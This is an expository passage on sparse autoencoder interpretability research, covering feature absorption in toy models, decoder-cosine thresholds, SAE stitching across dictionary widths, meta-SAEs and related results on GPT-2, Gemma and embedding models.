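Nobody has a complete list of the features that a language model represents. If two latents in an SAE for Gemma have a decoder cosine of 0.75, a researcher can read the texts that activate them and judge whether they look redundant, but cannot check that judgement against the true features. Synthetic data make the check possible. The experimenter chooses the feature directions, decides how often each feature fires and with which others, adds up the active directions to make an artificial activation, and trains an SAE on millions of these sums, so the experimenter knows what every latent should have been. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests SAE quality scores on synthetic models for the same reason, since an SAE's true quality can be computed only when the true features are known.

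A full check tests whether a latent's decoder points along a true feature and whether the latent fires when that feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that an SAE may learn a decoder direction that exactly matches a true feature, while the latent's encoder activation is almost never among the top k when that feature occurs.

### Four features and four latents

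Chanin and colleagues built the standard toy model of absorption. Its four features are perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space, and each always fires with a strength of 1. Feature 0 fires on 25 per cent of inputs and features 1, 2 and 3 on 5 per cent each. The researchers trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million activations. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly, so every pair of latents had a decoder cosine of zero.

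Their next experiment differed only in that feature 1 could not fire without feature 0, though it still fired on 5 per cent of all inputs. Feature 0 now corresponds to "starts with S" and feature 1 to "short". Latent 0 kept the correct decoder direction but stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present. Latent 1 still fired for feature 1, but its decoder now pointed along the sum of the two features. The latents for features 2 and 3 stayed correct. The two features have equal strength, so the absorption formula from the previous section applies with $c = 1$ and gives latents 0 and 1 a decoder cosine of 0.71, just above the usual threshold of 0.7. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes a similar contrast across earlier toy studies, in which ordinary SAEs generally find the true features in favourable conditions but fail in specific ways once the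 features form a hierarchy.

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. They consider a family of SAEs in which a parameter $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). If $g_0$ and $g_1$ are the directions of features 0 and 1, the general latent has encoder $g_0 - \delta g_1$ and decoder $g_0$, and the specific latent has encoder $g_1$ and decoder $g_1 + \delta g_0$. Every SAE in the family reconstructs the data perfectly, but when both features are present the activations add up to $2 - \delta$, so the L1 penalty falls as $\delta$ rises. The proof lets the specific latent's decoder exceed length 1, so at full absorption the activations add up to 1. With unit-length decoders they add up to 1.41, as in the previous section, which is still less than the total of 2 without absorption.

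### Less tidy hierarchies

Real features vary in strength, and few hierarchies are perfect. Chanin and colleagues relaxed the assumptions of constant strength and perfect hierarchy one at a time. In one experiment, the strength of feature 0 varied around 1. In another, feature 1 fired with feature 0 in 95 per cent of cases and alone in the other 5 per cent. The table gives the activations they report for sample inputs.

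| Experiment | Feature 0 | Feature 1 | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of feature 0 varies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 |
| Feature 1 sometimes fires alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

Both experiments produced partial absorption. An absorbing latent writes the two features in a fixed ratio, so it cannot match changes in their relative strength. When the strength of feature 0 varies, the general latent fires weakly to supply the missing amount. When that strength is 0.75, the specific latent writes enough of feature 0 and the general latent does not fire.

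We can calculate the decoder angle from these activations if we assume unit-length decoders and nearly perfect reconstruction. In the first experiment, the specific latent must supply one unit of feature 1 with an activation of 1.27, so its decoder has a component of $1/1.27 = 0.79$ along $g_1$. That leaves $\sqrt{1-0.79^2}$, or about 0.62, along $g_0$, which is its cosine with the general latent. As a check, $1.27 \times 0.62 + 0.22$ is 1.01, close to the true strength of feature 0. The same calculation for the second experiment gives a cosine of about 0.3. A search with a cosine threshold of 0.7 would miss both pairs, although the general latent is unreliable in each case.

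A stronger sparsity penalty can also make absorption worse and raise the decoder cosine. In a version of the second experiment, raising the L1 coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 turned partial absorption into full absorption. The general latent stopped firing on the overlap, and the decoder cosine rose from about 0.36 to about 0.7. The SAE also became less accurate, because its reconstruction of inputs with feature 1 alone now included half a unit of feature 0, which was absent from those inputs.

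Partial absorption also occurs beyond toy data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found both a hard form of absorption and a continuous, "soft" form in SAEs trained on visual data.

Absorption does not require an L1 penalty either. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a batch, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs while the average stays fixed. The data had 12 perpendicular features, including one parent and one child, and the SAE absorbed the parent when limited to an average of two latents per input. That limit was slightly too low, since the stated firing rates imply an average of 2.14 active features. Absorption let the SAE stay within the limit, because the average falls to 1.90 if one latent covers the parent and child together. The experiment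 therefore does not show whether absorption would also occur with enough active latents.

### Tied weights and the gap between encoder and decoder

Full absorption requires latents whose encoder and decoder directions differ. The general latent's encoder subtracts feature 1, so the latent stays off when feature 1 is present, while its decoder remains unchanged. The specific latent's decoder adds feature 0, but its encoder still detects only feature 1. A tied SAE cannot do this because each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. Its general latent would write a negative amount of feature 1 whenever it fired, and its specific latent would fire on feature 0 even without feature 1. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up study of toy SAEs, reports that tying the weights removes absorption from the four-feature model.

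Tying the weights also prevents absorption when the features overlap. In a harder version of the experiment, ten features share nine dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular. After optimisation, their cosines with one another were about 0.1 or -0.1, close to the Welch minimum of $1/9$. An untied SAE still absorbed feature 0 into the latent for feature 1, while a tied SAE recovered all ten features, although its reconstruction was no longer perfect. Overlap also affects the cosine test. If the true parent and child have cosine $s$, a latent that writes their sum has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+s)/2}$ with the parent, which is 0.75 for $s = 1/9$ and 0.67 for $s = -1/9$. A small difference in the angle between the true features can therefore determine whether the same fault falls above or below the threshold.

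Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between encoder and decoder might help detect absorption in real SAEs, but warn that it could have other causes. With the weights in their proof, each of the two latents at full absorption has a cosine of 0.71 between its encoder and decoder, compared with 1 for a latent that captures an independent feature. The cosine between the two decoders is 0.71, and the cosine between the two encoders is -0.71.

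A mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions is too common in language-model SAEs to be good evidence of absorption. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average encoder-decoder cosine of about 0.8 in SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and much lower values for Llama 3.1 8B. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found a median of 0.94 among latents that respond to families of related nouns in Pythia 160M. A cosine of 0.71 would therefore be unusual in the Pythia sample but not in Llama. Zhang and Wang regard the mismatch as natural and benign. Latents with similar decoders but opposed encoders would be a more specific sign of absorption, but real encoders also have to reject interference from thousands of other features, which could make this pattern harder to see.

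### Too many latents or too few

The four-feature SAE had exactly one latent for each feature, which nobody can arrange for a language model. *Broken Latents* therefore varied the number of latents. In one experiment, an untied SAE had eight latents for four independent, perpendicular features. It learned all four features correctly, and two of the four spare latents died. Of the other two spares, one duplicated a correct latent, and one fired when features 0 and 1 happened to occur together and output the sum of their directions.

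The cosine test would flag both faults, but it would not distinguish the composed latent from absorption. The duplicates have a cosine of 1. The composed latent has a cosine of about 0.71 with each of the latents for features 0 and 1, which is the value for full absorption, although neither feature is the parent of the other. The two latents it replaces stay off when it fires, so the firing patterns also look like absorption. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to notice that each feature often occurs without the other. A tied SAE with eight latents avoided both faults, and all four of its spare latents died.

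Tied SAEs can mix features when they have too few latents. *Broken Latents* trained tied SAEs with five latents on 20 perpendicular features that differed in strength and frequency. When the features were independent, the SAE cleanly recovered the five that contributed most to the reconstruction error. The paper then made feature 12, which the SAE had ignored, fire whenever feature 5 or feature 7 did. The latents for features 5 and 7 each took on part of feature 12 and a small negative part of the other's feature. All five latents were still perpendicular to one another.

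The effects of mixing on the cosine can cancel out. Ignoring lengths, suppose the two latents write $g_5 + a\,g_{12} - b\,g_7$ and $g_7 + a\,g_{12} - b\,g_5$. Their dot product is $a^2 - 2b$. The shared part of feature 12 raises the cosine and the negative parts lower it, so the cosine is zero when $b = a^2/2$. With $a = 0.4$, for example, $b$ need only be 0.08. No threshold on decoder cosine could reveal this fault, but the activations did, because each broken latent's distribution of firing strengths had several separate peaks, one for each combination of features that activated it.

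A shortage of latents may also explain why tying has not solved the problem in practice. *Broken Latents* reports what looked like absorption in tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, and says that SAEs for language models almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features.

In a toy model with one parent feature, two child features and one unrelated feature, even an SAE with a single latent mixed the parent with both children. The latent's encoder and decoder directions were nearly identical, so comparing them would not reveal the mixing. A latent in a small dictionary is therefore not a safe reference for the true direction of a general feature.

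A strong sparsity penalty can also remove distinctions altogether. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues analyse this with the geometry used earlier for splitting, in which each child adds a perpendicular part of its own, here of relative size $\alpha$, to a shared parent direction. The penalty is a fixed price $\lambda$ for each active latent. If $k$ children are present, writing each one separately costs $\lambda k$. Writing only the parent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is therefore cheaper when

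$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

They also call this outcome absorption, although it is a different fault from a general latent that fails to fire on some inputs where it should. In tests with trained TopK SAEs, the switch came within one active latent of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. A cosine search would miss this fault, because a dictionary that has lost the distinction between the children contains only the parent, which leaves nothing to flag. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the search would flag every pair of children in a dictionary that keeps them apart, because their decoder cosines are 0.8.

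### A score for the whole dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, use decoder cosines to judge whether an SAE has the right L0. Their measure is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of latents in a dictionary of width $m$:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}|\cos(d_i,d_j)|$$

In a toy model, the true L0 is the average number of features that fire on an input. If the SAE is limited to fewer latents per input than that, it has to leave some features out. A latent that fires can then reduce the error if its decoder direction includes a little of another feature that often fires with its own.

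Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give a worked example with two perpendicular features and an SAE that can use only one latent at a time. Feature 1 fires alone on 40 per cent of inputs, and both features fire on another 40 per cent. A dictionary with one correct latent for each feature has an average squared error of 0.4, because it leaves out feature 2 whenever both fire. If the first latent instead mixes features 1 and 2 in a 0.6 to 0.4 ratio, the error falls to about 0.15. The mixed latent has a cosine of 0.55 with the latent for feature 2.

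The same happens in training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran an experiment with five features and a true L0 of 2, in which feature 0 was positively correlated with each of the other four. They started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents per input. The latents for the other four features moved towards feature 0. With negative correlations they moved away from it, and with no correlation they did not move.

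The accompanying proof does not cover all these results. It concerns an SAE without bias terms, in which any two features that sometimes compete for a place should mix positively, whether or not they are correlated. The trained SAEs probably behaved differently because they had a decoder bias, which can supply the average amount of each feature, so that the latents only have to represent deviations from that average.

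When L0 is too low, this kind of mixing adds a small similarity to many pairs. If latents $i$ and $j$ have components $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ along a shared feature and are otherwise correct, their cosine is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. If every latent has a component of 0.3, every pair has a cosine of 0.09. A nearest-neighbour search with a threshold of 0.7 would flag no pairs, but $c_{dec}$ would rise from 0 to 0.09.

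The main test used 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained at an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. At 5, every latent was a mixture, and at 18, many but not all latents were correct. Across five seeds, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at the true L0. The result also held for JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate firing threshold for each latent. Choosing the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error would have favored the wrong dictionary. At an L0 of 5, the mixed SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary.

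The minimum was less exact when the researchers put the 50 features into 40 dimensions. They also trained SAEs with only 25 latents, and $c_{dec}$ was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most frequent features. Even at that L0, the latents contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own. The SAE with the lowest $c_{dec}$ in a series is therefore the least mixed, but it may still be considerably mixed.

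The true L0 is unknown for language models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared $c_{dec}$ with performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a few latents can classify text. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. For Llama, $c_{dec}$ had a clear minimum, as in the toy model. For layer 5 of Gemma, it was high at low L0, fell sharply as L0 increased, and then stayed almost flat over a wide range. In both models, probing worked best near an L0 of 200, just above the low-L0 range where $c_{dec}$ rose. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100, which this evidence suggests is too low.

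The researchers recommend using the measure to rule out an L0 that is clearly too low, not to find an exact optimum. One difficulty is that a single L0 may not suit all latents. At an L0 of 750 in Gemma, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

The measure also cannot identify which pair is faulty and, like other averages over all pairs, it barely changes when latents are duplicated. For 32,768 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, $c_{dec}$ would be about 0.017, and replacing half of them with exact copies of the other half would raise it by only 0.00003. The tied SAE with five perpendicular latents has a $c_{dec}$ of zero, even though two of its latents are mixtures.

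### From toy features to real ones

The toy models show that a sparsity penalty can produce absorption even when every feature is a perfectly linear direction. They are a poor guide to how large the resulting cosine between the parent and child latents will be, because their parent and child features nearly always have equal strength. If the child were five times as strong as the parent, full absorption would give a cosine of 0.20 instead of 0.71. Each latent's encoder and decoder would also be more closely aligned, with a cosine of about 0.98. Cosines can be this small in real models too. In Gemma 2 2B, the "short" latent that absorbs "starts with S" has a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear classifier's direction for that property.

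Most of these experiments use perpendicular features, so a correct dictionary has a cosine of zero between every pair of decoder directions, and any similarity must come from training. In a language model, two similar latents may instead reflect features that the model itself represents in similar directions.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removes some of the small toy models' simplifications. It generates activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations, unequal frequencies and a hierarchy that covers 10,880 of the features. A typical feature has an absolute cosine of 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. None of the SAE designs tested, each with 4,096 latents, recovered the features perfectly. The best design reached an average F1 of about 0.88 as a detector of true features, whereas supervised classifiers trained on the same activations reached 0.97.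 Having only four features therefore does not fully explain the failures in the small toy models.

Average firing strength, however, varies little in this benchmark, from 5.0 for the most frequent features to 4.0 for the rarest, and parents are at least as frequent as their children. A latent that fully absorbed its parent would therefore still have a cosine of roughly 0.71 to 0.78 with the parent's latent, which the usual test would easily detect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features, how much correlation or how much hierarchy a realistic dataset should have. The relative strength of parents and children is equally uncertain.

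## Different widths: tracing a parent feature to its splits

The closest substitute for a list of a language model's true features is a second dictionary of a different width, trained on the same activations. For example, the single base64 latent in a small dictionary helps show what the three base64 latents in a larger one have in common. A researcher can search for the latents that a parent split into by computing the cosine similarity between its decoder vector and those in the larger dictionary.

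### Early comparisons between widths

An early post, *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, reports this comparison for a 128-dimensional layer of a tiny language model. For each latent in a dictionary of 1,024, it gives the maximum cosine similarity with any latent in a dictionary of 8,192. The values have two peaks, one near 1 and one near 0.3. Latents in the upper peak reappear almost unchanged in the larger dictionary. Random vectors gave nearly the same distribution below 0.5, so the lower peak is what chance would produce.

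As the dictionaries grew from a width of 256 to 4,096, the share of latents with a close match fell from over 90 per cent to under 25 per cent, although the number of matched latents rose. The unmatched latents could be dead, fitting noise, or meaningful but not learned by the larger dictionary, and a cosine of 0.3 is compatible with all three.

Even when there are two separate peaks, latents don't all simply survive a change of width or vanish. Some split, and a child's cosine with its parent depends on how much the child adds. Bricken and colleagues found that related latents from three dictionaries clustered together by decoder direction, but they used activations to trace which latents refined which. For each pair of latents, they computed the cosine between the two sets of activations twice, once on the tokens where the first latent fired and once on the tokens where the second fired.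 They linked the pair if the larger value exceeded about 0.4.

Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had three latents for technical writing. The wider ones had much narrower latents, such as one for "the" in machine-learning text, which makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely as the next word. The links did not form a tree, because latents merged as well as split from one width to the next. The similarity search also missed some splits. A latent in the smallest dictionary fired on the token "P" wherever it began a word, and wider dictionaries had many "P" latents for different contexts. Bricken and colleagues found these by inspecting latents manually.

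### SAE stitching

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths using a four-step procedure called SAE stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the effect on reconstruction. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from the public Gemma Scope collection for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

1. For each latent in the larger dictionary, find its maximum cosine similarity with the smaller one.
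2. Call the latent "novel" if this value is below a threshold $\theta$, and a "reconstruction latent" if it is above. Novel latents should carry information that the smaller SAE lacks, while reconstruction latents should carry information that it already has.
3. Draw a line between every large-dictionary latent and every small-dictionary latent whose cosine exceeds $\theta$. This gives a bipartite graph, in which lines run only between the two dictionaries. Latents that connect through any chain of lines form a group.
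4. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE one at a time. Then, for each group, remove the small-dictionary latents and insert the large-dictionary latents that connect to them.

Each latent keeps its own encoder, so it fires exactly as it did in its original SAE. The new reconstruction is the sum of the chosen latents' decoder outputs plus a weighted average of the two decoder biases. The choice of bias hardly matters, because the biases of the GPT-2 SAEs had pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.997.

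Using these steps, Leask and colleagues moved gradually from the 768-latent SAE to the 12,288-latent one through three intermediate widths. Adding novel latents raised L0, while swapping groups usually lowered it. Both steps improved reconstruction on average, although most individual swaps made it slightly worse. The swaps mainly increased sparsity, which fits the idea that the larger SAE represents the same information with fewer active latents.

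Two latents, one from each of the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, are a good match. Both fire strongly on the word "with" and promote similar next tokens, and their cosine similarity is 0.99. But the larger dictionary also has a latent for "make sure" with no counterpart in the smaller one. Bussmann and Leask report in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* that its three closest matches are a latent for "suggest", "note" and "report" (0.35), one for "surely" and "no doubt" (0.30), and one for "protect" and "security" (0.30).

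Reconstruction errors support the view that the smaller SAE lacks this feature. The larger SAE's mean squared error is 0.29 higher when the "make sure" latent is active than when it is inactive. For the smaller SAE, the difference is 0.59, about twice as large. The pattern is similar on average across all 657 novel latents in the 1,536-latent dictionary.

A cosine of 0.3 is stronger evidence of similarity here than in the tiny model. The nearest neighbour among 8,192 random directions in 128 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.32, compared with about 0.11 among 768 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The closest match to "make sure" is therefore well above the GPT-2 baseline. The latents seem loosely related in meaning, but they do not replace "make sure".

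### Testing the 0.7 threshold

Bussmann and Leask tested the threshold by adding each of the 1,536 latents separately to the 768-latent SAE. They counted how many lowered the reconstruction error and how many raised it.

| Maximum cosine with the smaller dictionary | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.7 (novel) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 281 | 598 |

The "novel" label was right for 96 per cent of the latents that received it, but the "reconstruction" label was right for only 68 per cent, since nearly a third of these supposedly redundant latents improved the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues also plot an ROC curve, which shows how the rates of correct and false detections change with the threshold. The counts above give the point on that curve for a threshold of 0.7, where the rule labels as novel 69 per cent of the latents that lower the error and 5 per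 cent of those that raise it.

Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE at once reduced its error by almost 10 per cent, about half of the gap between the two SAEs. Between GPT-2 SAEs of equal width, about 94 per cent of latents had a match above 0.7, so about 6 per cent count as novel under the rule. When width increases from 768 to 1,536 latents, 43 per cent count as novel.

Bussmann and Leask call their choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, but a short calculation explains why it works. Let $e$ be the smaller SAE's error on an input, and suppose the added latent has unit direction $d$ and activation $a$. The squared error changes by

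$$\lVert e - a\,d\rVert^2 - \lVert e\rVert^2 = a^2 - 2a\,(d\cdot e)$$

Adding the latent therefore helps on average only if $\mathbb{E}[a\,(d\cdot e)]$ is greater than half of $\mathbb{E}[a^2]$. In other words, at least half of what the latent writes must be missing from the smaller SAE's output. Now suppose that the activation really does contain $a\,d$, and that the smaller SAE has one related latent with cosine $s$, which reproduces only the part along its own direction. The missing part then has length $a(1-s^2)$ along $d$, and adding the new latent helps if

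$$1 - s^2 > \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s < \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

No single threshold on the maximum cosine works in every case, because several latents in the smaller dictionary can each reproduce part of $d$. If those latents are perpendicular, then by the same calculation the new latent is redundant once the sum of their squared cosines with $d$ exceeds one half. Four latents with a cosine of 0.4 are enough, because $4 \times 0.16 = 0.64$. The maximum cosine is only 0.4, so a threshold of 0.7 would wrongly call the new latent novel.

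Something similar may explain the lower threshold for Gemma. Leask and colleagues found that latents from the 32,768-latent SAE tended to improve the 16,384-latent SAE only when their maximum cosine was below 0.4, so they used that as the threshold. The smaller Gemma dictionary has seven latents for every dimension of the activation space, whereas the smallest GPT-2 dictionary has one. A wider dictionary has more latents that each partly match a new direction and can together represent it. The two models and their SAEs also differ in other ways, so the calculation doesn't establish why the threshold is lower.

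Lowering the threshold also weakens the GPT-2 evidence for the method. The close agreement between decoder cosine and activation similarity, noted earlier, was checked only for pairs with cosines above 0.5, so the check does not cover the Gemma pairs between 0.4 and 0.5 that now count as matches.

Latents that pass the novelty test can still overlap with one another. Bussmann and Leask built combined dictionaries by adding latents with cosines below 0.7 from one SAE after another. One dictionary with about 40,000 latents reconstructed GPT-2's activations better than an ordinary SAE with 98,304. However, the combined dictionaries were much less sparse. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. The decoders also needed retraining after latents had been added from too many SAEs, because the new latents still shared some directions and their combined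 output along those directions was too large.

### Composed latents that look like splits

Stitching groups latents by similarity. In some of these groups, Leask and colleagues found large-dictionary latents that were similar to several small-dictionary latents at once, so the groups do not consist of a single parent in the small dictionary and its children in the large one. They interpret these as composed latents, which combine features that the smaller SAE represents separately.

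One illustration uses three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent them with six latents, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger SAE can instead have nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one fires. The larger dictionary contains no new information, but using one latent instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty, even if colour and shape are independent.

If all six directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the "blue square" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square". At a threshold of 0.7, "blue" matches "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle", as it would if it had split into three. But "square" also appears to split into three, and "blue square" is a child of both. Linking all the matching latents puts all fifteen in one group, so stitching would swap all six for all nine. The group shows that the two sets are related, but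 not that any one latent split.

Small changes to the example would push a parent's cosine below the threshold. If the colour is twice as strong as the shape, the composed latent's cosines are 0.89 with "blue" and 0.45 with "square". Only the first passes, so the latent looks like an ordinary child of "blue". With three equally strong properties, such as "large blue square", each cosine is 0.58 and the latent has no match. Stitching would label it novel, but adding it would make reconstruction worse because the squared cosines sum to 1, meaning the small dictionary can already represent all of it.

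Whether a latent in the larger dictionary counts as a split or a composition also depends partly on what the smaller dictionary contains. For example, the decoder direction of a latent for digits in base64 text may be the sum of a "base64" direction and a "digit" direction. If the smaller dictionary has a base64 latent but no digit latent, the new latent refines the base64 latent and adds information. If the smaller dictionary has both, the new latent combines them, even though its decoder direction is the same.

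Splits are also harder to trace when a feature varies continuously. In comments on the stitching post, Bussmann reports that one weekday latent in the 768-latent dictionary splits into latents for individual days in the 49,152-latent dictionary, and that the weekday latent lies close to their average. If seven directions all have cosine $s$ with one another, each has cosine $\sqrt{(1+6s)/7}$ with their average, so the days would all match the weekday latent at 0.7 once their mutual cosine reached about 0.4. But the larger dictionary also has latents that fire on several days, so the family doesn't divide cleanly into one parent and seven children. Latents that cover different parts of one continuous feature should have close neighbours, as *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* explains, whether or not any of them replaced a common parent.

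### Taking latents apart with meta-SAEs

If many latents are compositions, their directions should break down into a few shared parts. Leask and colleagues tested this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations. In their main example, they trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It used an average of four meta-latents to rebuild each direction.

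The meta-SAE explained 55.47 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. If the latents and meta-latents were random directions in 768 dimensions, the best four of the 2,304 meta-latents would explain only about 5 per cent of a typical latent. The decoder directions therefore share a great deal of structure, although the meta-SAE leaves about 45 per cent of their variance unexplained.

Some of the parts are easy to interpret. A latent for Albert Einstein breaks into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system breaks into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

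To test interpretability more widely, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's own description out of five. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The test is fairly lenient because the four wrong answers came from random latents, so recognising the general topic would often be enough. Each meta-latent's description was also based on the latents that use it, including the one the language model had to identify.

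Meta-latents resemble the latents of ordinary SAEs with similar widths. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from a smaller ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is good evidence that latents in larger dictionaries can be built from latents in smaller ones. A nearest-neighbour search can miss these relationships. The Einstein latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.39 with its closest match in the 3,072-latent GPT-2 dictionary, so stitching would classify it as novel, even though that dictionary has latents for science, prominent people and Germany.

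However, explained variance alone does not measure composition, because ordinary siblings also share a direction, and a meta-SAE can use their parent as a meta-latent. If each child consists equally of the parent's direction and a perpendicular part of its own, the parent accounts for half of the child's squared length. A dictionary full of ordinary splits could therefore have an explained variance near 55 per cent.

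The two cases can look similar, as the word "talk" shows. A GPT-2 latent for "talk" at a width of 24,576 has seven counterparts with cosines above 0.7 at a width of 49,152. In a meta-SAE trained on several widths together, the original latent uses a single meta-latent for talking or speaking. All seven counterparts use it too, and most add others, such as one for imperative verbs. This is a split in the usual sense, but each more specific latent is also a composition of "talk" with something else.

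*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) interprets meta-SAEs more cautiously, treating the variance they explain as a proxy for information shared between latents. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) goes further and penalises decoder directions that a meta-SAE can easily reconstruct.

### Parents that disappear and return

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features, since small dictionaries miss some and large ones combine others. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds each representation from a few of many fixed directions, and prove that wider dictionaries recover more of these directions, starting with the most common, if the data and sparsity meet further conditions. Many latents should then persist as width increases,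 and parents should eventually appear in the same dictionary as their children.

They tested this on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. They matched the latents in each dictionary one-to-one with those in every larger dictionary, requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. At a width of 4,096, 72.6 per cent of directions for Google's Gemini embedding model had a match in all five larger dictionaries, as did 69.4 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron embedding model. When they compared activations instead, the figures were 59.7 and 66.4 per cent. The activation search considered only a shortlist of candidates, so it may have missed some matches, but the lower figures could also mean that some latents keep their direction without firing on the same inputs.

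An example from the Gemini model shows that they may not. Peng and colleagues looked for latents that detect words starting with "a" and words starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as", then described each decoder direction as a mixture of the corresponding directions in the 131,072-latent dictionary. The table gives the main components of four latents and the percentage of each kind of word on which they fired.

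| Width | Main parts of the direction | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.91 "a" + 0.11 "as" + 0.08 "ab" | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 0.92 "a" + 0.10 "ah" | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 2,048 | 0.85 "ab" + 0.36 "a" | 0 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| 131,072 | "a" | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

The general latent's direction hardly changes between widths of 512 and 2,048. If the parts that the table leaves out are unrelated, the two directions have a cosine of about 0.84, so the parent would appear to have survived in a search. But at width 2,048, the general latent misses most words that start with "ab", "ap" and "as". On "ab" words, the "ab" latent writes some of the general direction instead, which is absorption as defined at the start.

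The cosine search also misses the link between the parent and this child. Under the same assumption, the "ab" latent's cosine with the general latent from the smallest dictionary is about 0.4, far below 0.7. Its cosine with the "ab" latent in the largest dictionary is roughly 0.85, so a search would match those two without revealing that the first also writes part of "a". The geometric model of absorption predicts both errors when the specific feature is stronger than the general one.

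At a width of 131,072, a general latent again fires on nearly all the words. Peng and colleagues also found that the median cosine among latents for "a" prefixes fell from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072. They interpret the smaller dictionaries' directions as "molecules", mixtures that separate into their components when the dictionary has enough latents.

This recovery may be due less to width than to the number of active latents per input, which also rose, from 32 at widths of 512 and 2,048 to 64 at 32,768 and 128 in the largest SAE. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents too, the general latent no longer disappeared at middle widths. They suggest that allowing too few active latents may be the main cause of the splitting.

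This may also explain part of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 SAEs had an L0 between 35 and 44 at every width. If that was too low, training would still have strongly favored combining features in their wider dictionaries, despite the extra latents. The two studies used different kinds of model, so a direct test would have to vary width and L0 separately on the same activations. The description of the prefix latents is also limited because it takes the largest dictionary's directions as the components, which makes those directions appear pure by construction.

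A mismatch in direction can mislead as well. Peng and colleagues prove that their hierarchical guarantee applies to when latents fire, and does not fix their decoder directions. Suppose a parent has direction $a_P$ and strength $z_P$, and a child has direction $a_C$ and strength $z_C$. If the child appears only with the parent, then for any $\lambda \geq 0$

$$z_P\,a_P + z_C\,a_C = (z_P + \lambda z_C)\,a_P + z_C\,(a_C - \lambda a_P)$$

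On the right-hand side, the parent latent fires more strongly when the child is present, and the child latent subtracts the excess. Both fire on exactly the right inputs, and the reconstruction is perfect. If the original directions are perpendicular and $\lambda = 2$, the child's new direction has a cosine of only 0.45 with its old one. A search between dictionaries would classify the child latent as novel, although it detects the same feature.

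### Following the parent's activity

Decoder cosine can produce a shortlist of related latents if the researcher calibrates the threshold for each model. To find out whether a parent split, was partly absorbed or merged with another feature, the researcher also has to check where its activity went. Suvorikova and colleagues offer a way to do this with fractional matches instead of yes-or-no ones. They give each latent a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total energy (mean squared activation). They then use optimal transport to move one set of weights onto another while minimizing the total of weight times distance, where latents with similar activations are close together.

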